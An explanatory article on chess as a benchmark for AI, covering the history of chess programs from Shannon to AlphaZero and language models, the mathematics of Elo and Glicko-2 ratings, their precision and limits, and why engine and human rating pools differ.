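# Chess as a benchmark for AI: what Elo ratings and puzzle accuracy measure

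## Why has chess been used to measure what machines can do?

Since about 1950, researchers have used chess to measure what machines can do. They write a program, have it play, and place the results on the scale already used for human players. The first programs ran on room-sized computers and followed rules that people had worked out by hand. Later ones learned by playing against themselves. Since 2023, researchers have also tested general language models, the systems behind chatbots, which were not built for chess.

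### What makes the game convenient

Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The rules define which moves are legal and what counts as winning. The game is difficult, but not impossibly so. Its discrete pieces and squares suit a digital computer. Finally, people generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking.

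Chess is useful for measurement mainly because a game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody has to grade it. Google made much the same point in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* in August 2025, when it launched the Game Arena, a platform on which AI models play one another. Google added that such a test gets harder as the opponents improve, whereas a fixed list of questions stops being informative once models answer nearly all of them correctly.

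A model may also have seen the answers to a fixed list of questions. Shannon considered a chess machine that would look up its answers in a "dictionary" with the right move for every position, but he dismissed the idea because there are roughly 10^43 positions. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number at 10^47. Calculating every game to its end is also impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give about a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

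Memory helps at the start of a chess game because every game begins from the same position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took training positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and test positions from a thousand games played a month later. Of the test positions, 14.7% also appeared in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. After those moves, virtually every new game reaches positions not found in earlier recorded games.

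Chess also has a rating scale that allows programs to be compared with people. Tournament players have an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength defined so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. Around 2200 a player counts as a master, and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. A program that plays rated games is placed on the same scale as these players. *Computer Chess*, in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, proposed using that rating to measure how far artificial intelligence still was from its goals, since organised chess had been rating people for some forty years.

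Other games have clear rules and results too, and early researchers tried checkers, Nim and Go. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that researchers chose chess more for the culture around it than for anything in the game itself. Players had long written their games down in a standard notation, so researchers had an archive of matches, openings and puzzles in nearly machine-readable form. Chess was also far better known than Go outside Asia, and it had prestige as a mark of intellect.

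Chess gained another advantage as a benchmark only after machines became better at it than people. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) notes that the best programs, given enough computing time, now play so well that researchers can treat their evaluation of a move as correct for practical purposes. A single game therefore provides dozens of graded decisions as well as a result.

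### How a program chooses a move

An engine is a program built to play chess; Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are two of the strongest. Engines generally choose a move by combining search, which examines possible future moves and replies, with evaluation, which gives a numerical score to the positions where the search stops.

Shannon sketched a way to evaluate positions and a way to search through moves. The sample evaluation counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and subtracts the opponent's total. It then takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Shannon offered these last two figures only as rough estimates. For the search, suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so White should choose the move with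 the best worst case. In Shannon's example the worst cases are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Repeating this reasoning over more moves gives the procedure programmers call minimax.

Two refinements made minimax practical. Engines play out pending captures before they evaluate a position, because a material count taken halfway through an exchange of queens would show one side a queen ahead just before the other recaptures. Alpha-beta pruning skips lines that provably cannot affect the choice of move. Shannon expected a program that examined every move to be slow and weak, and preferred one that examined only promising moves, but this expectation proved wrong as hardware improved. Ensmenger describes how a faster computer made a minimax program stronger with no new ideas about chess, so researchers could show measurable progress every year.

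Engines report their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +150 for White means an advantage worth about a pawn and a half. The trouble with this unit is that a pawn matters a great deal in a level position and hardly at all in one that is already won. Lichess therefore converts centipawns, *c*, into a win probability:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

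A level position gives a win probability of 50%, an extra pawn 59%, an extra knight or bishop about 75% and an extra queen over 96%. Losing a pawn from a level position lowers it by about 9 percentage points, while losing one when nine pawns ahead lowers it by less than 2. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) grade moves on this scale using the Lichess cut-offs: a drop of at least 10 points is an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder. They caution that the grades can depend on the engine's setup. The name "win probability" is a little misleading, since strong players often draw level positions. It is better read as an expected score, the average points per game with a draw worth half a point.

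Some neural networks choose chess moves without searching ahead. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the win probability after each legal move in their training positions, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to predict those estimates from the position. To play, the program scores each legal move once and picks the highest. It doesn't examine the opponent's possible replies, so it relies on what the network learned in training.

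### The record from 1966 to AlphaZero

Mac Hack VI, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first computer to play in a tournament. According to *Computers and Chess*, it drew one game and lost four at a Massachusetts amateur championship in 1966, and received a rating of 1243 from the United States Chess Federation (USCF). The next spring it beat a human player rated 1510.

At about this time the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories. The AI pioneer John McCarthy made the comparison famous. His *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) suggests that Kronrod may have needed it to answer physicists who resented losing computer time to a game. McCarthy imagines a critic telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan to study elephants instead of flies because elephants are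 far more useful. The reply is that a generation of flies takes two weeks, thousands fit in a bottle, and they cost little to feed. Chess was likewise supposed to be easy to experiment on and to give results that would carry over to something larger.

In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up the Fredkin Prize, which used the human rating scale to set a series of targets for machines. The first tier paid $5,000 to the makers of Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine that, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, became the first program with the American master title in 1983. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the Carnegie Mellon team behind the machine Deep Thought, announced in the AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, that Deep Thought had qualified for the $10,000 second tier by performing above 2500 over 25 consecutive games.

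Hsu's announcement reports the numbers more carefully than later accounts do. It gives Deep Thought's performance rating, the strength implied by those 25 games alone, as about 2660 on the USCF scale, and notes that this scale usually runs 70 to 100 points above that of FIDE, the international federation. The machine's rating was therefore roughly 2560 to 2590 in international terms, still above the prize threshold. Time called the award a prize for a grandmaster rating, and the Chessprogramming wiki calls it one for reaching international master status, a lower title, but the threshold is a better guide than either label. Requiring 25 games was sensible because Deep Thought was erratic. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) records that it tied for second among more than twenty masters in May 1988 and for eighteenth at the U.S. Open in August, where hardware and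 software bugs hurt its play.

The last tier, $100,000, was for beating the world champion in a regulation match and had no rating threshold. IBM's Deep Blue did this in May 1997, defeating Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. The match settled the contest as a public event, but six games against one opponent give only a rough estimate of a machine's rating.

Deep Blue relied on a hand-built evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. These outputs guide a search, which picks better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and the actual results of the games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports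 that AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72, while examining 80 thousand positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The same method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, and *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first system to show that a game program could be both general and strong.

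The match gave each program one minute per move. This limit on thinking time, called the time control, should be reported with any result. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer test with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Counting each draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second. The hardware had also changed, so the time control may not be the cause, but AlphaZero clearly has no single score against Stockfish. Time controls vary even more in human chess. Games that count towards the grandmaster title give each player at least two hours, while blitz, the most common format in the research on language models, gives each player a few minutes for the whole game.

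### From beating people to studying play

In *AI as Sport*, written just after Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race: "we would have very fast fruit flies". He asked for tournaments that severely limited computation, so that better ideas would win instead of faster machines.

The 1989 lecture illustrates this worry with a position from Hans Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which White wins by walking the king around a group of pawns and capturing one of them. Berliner had argued in 1974 that a program looking five half-moves ahead would miss this. McCarthy asked entrants at the 1989 computer championship to try it, and every program found the solution by brute force within twenty seconds. A person finds it with a short plan, which is no harder if the king starts four moves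 further away, but a search then has more positions to examine. A test that recorded only the answer would give the person and the program the same mark.

Once engines were far stronger than any human, much of the research turned to how they play. Kasparov, writing after AlphaZero appeared, noted that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue, but he still called chess a "laboratory of cognition". Grandmasters studied how AlphaZero gave up material for long-term pressure. Bhaskar and colleagues list two further lines of work. One extracts chess concepts from inside networks such as AlphaZero's. The other builds programs like Maia, which predict the moves a human of a given level would make, including their mistakes.

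Language models revived the question of whether a machine can play chess at all. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model for following written instructions, could play, although until then a program had to be explicitly designed for the game to be any good at it. Chess is of interest here because it shows what a general system can do in a domain where others can check every move, though nobody expects such models to challenge Stockfish. Their ratings now range from beginner to strong club player or better.

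A language model needs the game as text, usually in one of two formats. FEN describes a single position in one line. The starting position is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`. The line lists the pieces row by row, with capitals for White, then whose turn it is, who may still castle, whether a pawn can be captured *en passant*, and two move counters. Shannon's 1950 list of what defines a position has almost the same items. PGN records the moves of a whole game, as in `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6`. The choice of format can affect play. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, but a player who sees only a FEN line cannot tell that this is about to happen, because the line doesn't include earlier positions.

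Researchers commonly measure a program's chess ability in three ways, and Ruoss and colleagues report all three. A tournament Elo comes from games that the evaluators run among a fixed group of programs. Ruoss and colleagues ran 400 games for each pair. A platform rating comes from games against people or bots on a site such as Lichess or Chess.com. Puzzle accuracy is the share of puzzles that a program solves. Each puzzle is a position with one clearly best move or sequence of moves, and the program normally has to find the entire sequence.

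## What does an Elo rating say, and how is it calculated?

The Elo rating system is named after Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Milwaukee who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation from 1959. Earlier rating systems combined a player's percentage score with the strength of the opposition. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Elo objects that their formulas had no derivation and so might hide false assumptions, and he builds a replacement from probability theory. The American federation adopted Elo's system in 1960 and FIDE did so in 1970. According to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*, Bobby Fischer topped the first international list in 1971 with a rating of 2760.

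### The expected score

Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following the bell curve that statisticians call a normal distribution. The spread is the same for everyone: a standard deviation of 200 points, so about two-thirds of performances fall within 200 points of the average. The difference between two players' performances then follows a bell curve too, and the share of that curve above zero is the expected score. A logistic curve gives nearly the same predictions and is easier to compute with, so most software uses this formula for player A's expected score against player B:

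$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When Anatoly Karpov played Viktor Korchnoi in Moscow in 1974, Karpov was rated 2715 and Korchnoi 2645. The exponent in the expected-score formula for Karpov is therefore −70/400, or −0.175. Ten to that power is 0.668, so Karpov's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.668), or 0.60 points per game. Over the 24 games of the match, that comes to 14.4 points, compared with the 12.5 he actually scored.

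An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 0.60 is not the same as a 60% chance of winning. It fits a player who wins 60% of games and loses the rest, and it equally fits one who wins 20% and draws 80%. The formula gives only the expected score, not the shares of wins, draws and losses.

FIDE still uses tables based on the normal curve. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older FIDE handbook text, describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to them. That is true for opponents of similar strength. For example, a 76% score means a gap of about 200 points under both methods. The results differ more when one side wins nearly every game. A 99% score converts to 677 points in FIDE's table and to 798 points under the logistic formula. The difference rarely matters in human tournaments, but evaluators of AI systems often pair very unequal players.

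Only the differences between ratings have meaning. If FIDE added 500 points to every player's rating, every prediction would stay the same. Elo set the level of a strong amateur at 2000 because American players were used to that number, and he calls the choice arbitrary. As with temperatures in Celsius, ratios between ratings are not meaningful, so a 2000-rated player is not twice as strong as a 1000-rated one. A given rating difference predicts the same ratio between two players' expected scores anywhere on the scale, and that ratio grows tenfold with every 400 points of difference.

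A new set of ratings needs an anchor, a player whose known rating ties it to an existing scale. Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament by giving their largest transformer the rating of 2299 it had earned against bots on Lichess. If that rating had been 2399, all eleven programs in the tournament would have gained 100 points. The transformer's tournament Elo matches its Lichess rating because it was set to that value, so the match is not evidence that the two methods agree. Even with an anchor, a rating describes results within one pool of players, and the same player can have quite different ratings in different pools.

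### Three calculations under one name

Chess federations mostly update ratings as results come in. The new rating is

$$R' = R + K(S - E)$$

where *S* is the actual score, *E* the expected score and *K* a constant that sets how far one result can move the rating. Suppose a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800. The expected score was 0.24, so with *K* = 20 the winner gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. A draw would have brought 5 points, and a loss would have cost 5. The same formula has an odd consequence for the Moscow match. With *K* = 10, Karpov's rating changes by 10 × (12.5 − 14.4), a loss of 19 points for winning by less than expected.

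A large *K* lets a rating follow real improvement quickly but also makes it fluctuate more with luck. FIDE's regulations (2023) set *K* at 40 for new players until they have played 30 games, 20 for most players, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. FIDE estimates that at *K* = 10, a new rating replaces the old one after about 75 games. As an exception to the formula, FIDE counts any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so a strong player always gains something for a win. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that FIDE ended this cap for players rated 2650 or higher, who could otherwise gain at least 0.8 points for every win over a much weaker opponent.

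Updating a rating after each game works badly for a program that nobody has rated before, because the result depends on the starting value and on *K*. If a program starts at 1500 and draws 30 games in a row against opponents rated 2000, those games suggest that it is about as strong as they are. But updating leaves it at about 1735 with *K* = 20, and at about 1885 with *K* = 40. For example, the developers of ChessLLM, a language model trained on chess positions, rated it this way, using matches against weakened versions of Stockfish. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, notes that they did not disclose their *K*, and that their figure differs from the performance rating of 1530 that the match results imply.

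A performance rating avoids this by ignoring the player's earlier rating. It is the rating at which the expected score in a block of games would equal the actual score. The usual shortcut is to take the opponents' average rating and add the rating gap that corresponds to the player's percentage score. Elo gives the example of the 1975 tournament at Wijk aan Zee, where Lajos Portisch scored 10.5 points in 15 games against opponents averaging 2527. A 70% score corresponds to a gap of 149 points, which gives a performance rating of 2676. Portisch entered the tournament with a rating of 2635, and updating that with *K* = 10 gives 2643, which is also a correct Elo calculation from the same 15 games.

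Applied to the Moscow match, the shortcut gives Karpov 2659 and Korchnoi 2701, so the loser appears to have played better. This happens because each player's figure starts from the other's rating. For matches, Elo instead measures both players from their average rating, which gives 2687 and 2673. Elo also advises against averaging opponents' ratings when they span more than about 600 points, because the result can be far off. Suppose a program plays half its games against opponents rated 1000 and half against opponents rated 2000, and scores 75% overall. The shortcut gives 1500 + 191, or 1691. But a player rated 2000 would score nearly 100% against the weaker group and 50% against the stronger one, which is about 75% overall, so the correct rating is about 2000. This mistake is easy to make when a program is tested against a wide range of engine levels.

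The third calculation fits everyone's rating at once. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logistic formula in another form. Each player has a positive strength, and A's expected score against B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and A never meets C. The odds are 3 to 1 in each pairing, and multiplying them gives 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A would score 90% against C. On the Elo scale, A is 191 points above B, and B is 191 points above C.

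With more players and inconsistent results, no set of ratings reproduces every score exactly, so software searches for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. With those ratings, each player's total expected score equals their total actual score. The order of the games has no effect, and there is no *K* to choose. FIDE also started with this method. Elo credits James Warren with the computer program for "self-consistent ratings" that made the first international list possible.

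BayesElo is a widely used program of this kind. It adds a mild prior, equivalent to a few imaginary draws, which keeps ratings from becoming extreme when there are few games. Ruoss and colleagues used it on the 22,000 games of their tournament. A joint fit makes the best use of the data when the programs are fixed and have all played one another, because it counts every game equally.

### What Glicko-2 adds

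A plain Elo rating doesn't show how uncertain it is, so a player with five games gets the same kind of number as a player with five thousand. Glicko-2, the method Lichess uses, also stores a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility, which reflects how erratic the player's results have been. The deviation shrinks as a player completes games and grows again during a long absence. It also replaces *K* in determining how much a rating changes after a game. Ratings change more when the deviation is large, so established players' ratings change slowly. A result against an opponent of uncertain strength counts for less.

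*Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) used Glicko-2 to rate small language models trained on the games of individual grandmasters. Each model started at 1500 with a deviation of 350, so its usual 95% interval, the rating plus or minus two deviations, ran from 800 to 2200. It then played 600 games, 100 against each of Stockfish's six lowest levels.

The interval after those games accounts for luck in the results, but not for errors in the ratings the evaluators assigned to the opponents. If all six Stockfish levels were 150 points weaker than their listed ratings, the model's rating would be about 150 points too high, and its interval would be just as narrow.

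### How precise is a rating?

The precision of a rating follows from the number of games and the score. Suppose a program plays *n* games against opponents of known rating, with no draws, and its true expected score is *p*. The result of a single game has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the average over *n* games has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

To express this in rating points, turn the Elo formula round. The gap that corresponds to a score of *p* is

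$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and its slope shows how many points *D* moves for a small change in *p*:

$$\frac{dD}{dp} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{p(1-p)} \approx \frac{174}{p(1-p)}$$

Multiplying the standard error of the score by this slope gives the standard error of the rating:

$$SE \approx \frac{174}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

At an even score this is 347 divided by the square root of *n*. For 32 games it comes to 61 points, and a 95% interval extends about twice as far, to ±120. The same calculation for other cases gives these 95% margins:

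| Games | Score 50% | Score 75% | Score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±120 | ±139 | ±201 |
| 100 | ±68 | ±79 | ±114 |
| 400 | ±34 | ±39 | ±57 |
| 1,000 | ±22 | ±25 | ±36 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Lopsided scores give wider margins because an expected win provides little information. The formula is only a rough guide for short tests with lopsided scores, since the true interval is not symmetrical.

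Elo's own reliability table gives smaller errors, about 283 divided by the square root of *n*. For 30 games, it lists a standard deviation of 52 points, compared with 63 from the derivation above. The smaller figure would be right if each game showed how far apart the two performances were, but a win shows only which was better.

The formula also assumes that the opponents' ratings are exact and the games are independent. Games between computer programs can be far from independent, because two deterministic programs starting from the same position will play the same game every time, and 400 copies of a game give no more information than one. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by starting tournament games from a range of standard openings and, on Lichess, by adding a little randomness to the first five moves. Each program played 4,000 tournament games, for which the formula gives about ±11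 points at an even score, but they report intervals of ±15 to ±25. Much of the difference probably comes from the many very uneven pairings, since the programs' ratings ran from 1777 to 2935.

### Perfect scores

A player who loses every game has no finite rating estimate, because the score *p* is 0 and the logarithm in the formula for *D* goes to minus infinity. Lowering any proposed rating makes the losses more probable. The standard error is also undefined, because its denominator is zero. For a player who wins every game, the logarithm goes to plus infinity and the standard error is again undefined.

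Any published number for such a player is therefore a convention. FIDE's regulations call the gap "necessarily indeterminate" but list it as 800 points. For newcomers, FIDE avoids the problem by discarding a first event in which the player scored zero and adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's initial results.

The convention used to rate a player who loses every game can change the result considerably. If a language model loses all 32 games of a test, as at least one has, FIDE's table puts it 800 rating points below its opponents. Adding two imaginary draws against equally strong opponents would give it 1 point from 34 games, which corresponds to 607 rating points below. The losses alone suggest that the model is probably at least 400 rating points weaker than its opponents, because if its true expected score were above about 9%, it would have had less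 than a 5% chance of losing every game, assuming no draws. They don't limit how much weaker it could be. Testers can address this by finding opponents weak enough for the model to score some points against.

### Can one number describe a player?

The Elo system assumes that a player's strength is a single number and that rating gaps add up. If A is rated 191 points above B, and B 191 points above C, then A should score 90% against C. Real results may not fit these assumptions, even when everyone agrees on who is best.

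*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a simple example in which player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 easily beats player 3. Suppose player 1 scores 55% against each opponent and player 2 scores 95% against player 3. Player 1 should rank first because they beat both opponents, but when all pairs play equally often, fitting the Elo ratings jointly ranks players by total score. Player 1 averages 1.10 points from one game against each opponent, and player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.95, or 1.40. The fit therefore places player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 1 will score 39% in their games, instead of the true 55%.

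Bertrand and colleagues solve this by giving each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Elo's model assumes that all players are equally consistent, the same-spread assumption from the beginning of the derivation. A program that usually plays well but sometimes blunders its queen would violate this assumption.

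Cycles are a more serious problem. Suppose A scores 75% against B, B scores 75% against C, and C scores 75% against A, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three get the same rating, so Elo wrongly predicts a 50% score for every pairing. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an extension called m-Elo that keeps the ordinary rating and gives each player extra numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results.

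When there are cycles, the choice of participants can also change the ranking. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that near-copies of one player can distort everyone else's Elo. This would not happen if the Elo model held exactly. In the rock-paper-scissors example, adding a second copy of C gives B two opponents it beats easily and A two opponents that beat it. Fitting all the ratings together then puts B 88 points above A, although A still scores 75% against B. Tournaments among several versions of the same program, which are common in AI research, therefore need some care.

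Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in over a billion human games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They sorted players into narrow rating bands, calculated the average result between each pair of bands, and counted the trios in which the first band beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. These cycles were most common between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and became rarer towards both ends of the scale.

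These results are weaker evidence against Elo than they may seem. The cycles are between rating bands, so they don't show that individual players beat each other in a cycle. One band counted as beating another if its average score was even slightly above 50%, so chance alone will produce some cycles among bands of nearly equal strength. Where two bands had not played each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's prediction, which cannot create a cycle. Most players are rated between 1300 and 1700, so bands in that range probably needed the fewest predictions, which could explain part of the peak.

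Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead, using 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, so that each pair's score was fairly well known, their method recovered a fully transitive ordering. Results from the video game StarCraft II were less orderly, even with more than 200 meetings per pair. Sanjaya and colleagues also found few cycles among strong chess players, so one ranking seems to work well for them. There is less evidence for players at or below club strength, which includes many language models, and neither study included language models.

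The last assumption is that a player's strength stays constant while it is being measured. Elo knew that people's strength varies, and compared rating them to measuring the position of a cork bobbing on water with a metre stick that is waving in the wind. A chess engine's strength does not drift if its version, settings, hardware and time limit stay the same, so last year's games are as informative as today's. A language model offered over the internet may change in strength if its developer updates it under the same name.

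### Draws between strong engines

Strong engines draw most of their games against one another, which pushes scores towards 50% and rating gaps towards zero. If a share *d* of games are drawn and the better engine wins all the others, it scores 1 − *d*/2, and its lead is

$$D_{\max} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}$$

If two engines draw half their games, the Elo lead calculated from those games cannot exceed 191 points, even if the weaker engine never wins. If they draw 90%, the limit falls to 35 points.

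AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish show how much draws can shrink a rating gap. AlphaZero never lost in the 100-game match, yet its 64% score corresponds to a lead of only 100 Elo points. In the 1,000-game match, the lead was 52 points. Without the draws, AlphaZero won 96% of the games in that longer match, which would correspond to a lead of about 565 points. Both figures for the longer match are correct, but the larger one covers only decisive games, while Elo ratings are based on average points per game, including draws.

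A 50-point gap at the top of an engine list can therefore mean that the weaker engine almost never beats the stronger one, while the same gap between club players, who draw less often, means that each regularly beats the other. Ratings of top engines also depend on how often the test conditions produce draws. Sharper starting positions or shorter time limits tend to produce more wins and losses, which can widen the rating gaps between the same programs.

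Draws help the evaluator by making results less variable. A draw rate of *d* lowers the variance of a single game from *p*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *p*) − *d*/4. For Karpov and Korchnoi, who drew 19 of their 24 games, this reduces the 95% margin from ±139 points to about ±63. Their result corresponds to a gap of 14 points, which is still consistent with the 70-point gap between them before the match. In AlphaZero's longer match, the margin is only about ±8 points, so luck cannot explain its 52-point lead.

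## Why can one player have several different ratings?

Two ratings of the same player can differ by chance or because they come from different rating pools. A rating pool is the set of players whose games against one another determine a rating scale.

The engine Safrad 2.2 had very different ratings in different pools. At the start of 2022, it was rated 1008 on the blitz list of CCRL, a volunteer group that runs matches between engines, and 1705 on Lichess, where it played both people and bots (accounts operated by programs). In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman noticed that it usually gained points against people and lost them to other engines. Counting only its last fifty slower blitz games against people, he got a performance rating of about 1800.

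### Who plays whom, and how fast

The main rating systems differ in almost everything that could affect a number:

| System | Who plays | Speed | Starting value | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDE | People, in tournaments | At least 60 to 120 minutes each; separate rapid and blitz ratings | First results, plus two imaginary draws against 1800-rated players | Elo updates |
| US Chess | People, in American tournaments | Mostly slow; separate quick and blitz ratings | Estimate from age or another rating | Elo-type updates designed by Mark Glickman |
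| Lichess | People and bots, online | Separate ratings from bullet to classical | 1500 | Glicko-2 |
| Chess.com | Mostly people, online | Separate bullet, blitz, rapid and daily ratings | Level the newcomer selects | Glicko |
| CCRL | Programs only | Separate blitz and slower lists | None | Joint fit with BayesElo |

The starting rating mostly sets the general level of the pool. If Lichess had started everyone at 1200 instead of 1500, its ratings would have settled about 300 points lower.

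Speed matters more, because people differ in how much they gain from extra time. FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player if either player is rated 2400 or higher, 90 minutes if either is rated 1800 or higher, and 60 minutes otherwise. All of these are far longer than a blitz game.

Two systems can also process the same results differently. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* points out that Lichess updates ratings after every game, while Glicko-2 was designed for batches of games. FIDE and US Chess both process games in batches.

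### Converting one rating into another

People estimate conversions from players who have a rating in both systems. For Lichess blitz and FIDE's standard rating, the forum user Ferdy, in the same TalkChess thread, used 5,727 Lichess players who listed a FIDE rating, and in December 2021 fitted a straight line:

$$\text{FIDE} \approx 181 + 0.835 \times \text{Lichess blitz}$$

Ferdy's line converts a Lichess rating of 1500 to a FIDE rating of 1433, and 2500 to 2267. It fits Magnus Carlsen's ratings of 3206 on Lichess and 2856 from FIDE almost perfectly. A later analysis, *From Lichess to the Board*, used 1,606 players with blitz ratings above 2000 and estimated the FIDE rating as 221 + 0.822 × Lichess blitz. This formula converts 2500 to 2276, 9 points above Ferdy's figure, so the average relationship is fairly well established for strong players.

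Individual players vary much more. Ferdy's formula has a typical error of 159 points, so an estimate for one person could easily be 300 points off. Among players on Ferdy's list with FIDE ratings from 2600 to 2700, Lichess blitz ratings range from 2255 to 3030, although Ferdy wasn't sure all the FIDE ratings were correct.

The true spread is probably even wider. Ferdy dropped players whose two ratings differed by more than 400 points, and *From Lichess to the Board* used a similar limit of 450, which removed 12.7% of profiles. Some of these were obvious jokes, such as a FIDE rating of 3000 next to a blitz rating below 2200, but the filter also removes people who really are much better at one kind of chess than the other.

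ChessMonitor's *Calculate your ELO based on your or Lichess online ratings* (2023) avoided some of the false entries by matching 603 Lichess accounts to FIDE's official list. It reports that its estimates should be within 118 points for 95% of players, which would be far more precise than Ferdy's. But it also reports that Lichess ratings explain 65% of the variation in FIDE ratings. Together, the two figures imply that the players' FIDE ratings have a standard deviation of only about 100 points, which is implausibly narrow for a mixed group of online players, so Ferdy's error is a safer guide.

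These formulas also work in only one direction. Ferdy rearranged the equation to estimate Lichess ratings from FIDE ratings, which made 100 more FIDE points correspond to 120 more on Lichess. A separate fit in that direction would give only about 98, because predictions from a fitted line tend to be closer to the average than the actual ratings are. Kaufman explained the 120-to-100 ratio by the smaller share of draws in blitz, but at least some of the difference comes from the fitting method.

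Errors accumulate when ratings are converted through several systems. In *ChessGoals.com Rating Comparisons*, SmarterChess linked Chess.com blitz to US Chess using thousands of players, then used a formula by Glickman to convert US Chess ratings to FIDE. The Lichess figures came from a survey. The resulting averages are still within 45 points of those in *From Lichess to the Board*.

### Engine lists

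The May blitz list from CCRL (2026) covers 2,782 programs and almost two million games. Each side has the equivalent of two minutes plus one second per move on a particular Intel processor. Stockfish 17.1 leads with a rating of 3792. Pohl (2026), who runs another list, defines the same version's rating as 3854 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines this strong have no realistic human rating.

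In *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) asked why CCRL rates Stockfish 17.1 at almost 3800 in blitz but 3600 in slower games, and suggested that one figure must be wrong. John Kominek replied that the two lists are unconnected pools. Each can rank its own engines correctly, but no games link the two lists.

Kominek also described an experiment in which weak links between players badly distorted the ratings. Several versions of Stockfish played one another with a limit on how many positions they could examine per move. Above about 260,000 positions, each version played only against copies of itself with different limits. The calculated ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 rose past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off near 3600. The newer versions could always draw some games, even against a copy with a much higher limit, so the rating gaps between copies stopped growing. Kominek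 had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 at the same limit.

Ratings can also change because of how they are calculated. In January 2024, many weaker engines on the CCRL blitz list suddenly dropped by about 120 points, as Vanthoor (2024) noticed in *CCRL rating list*. CCRL had set its rating program, BayesElo, to estimate the effects of draws and of playing White from CCRL's own games instead of using the default values. This stretched the whole scale, although no engine had become weaker. Before the change, Kaufman had found in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* that CCRL and CEGT, another engine list, agreed near 3500 but differed by 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs.

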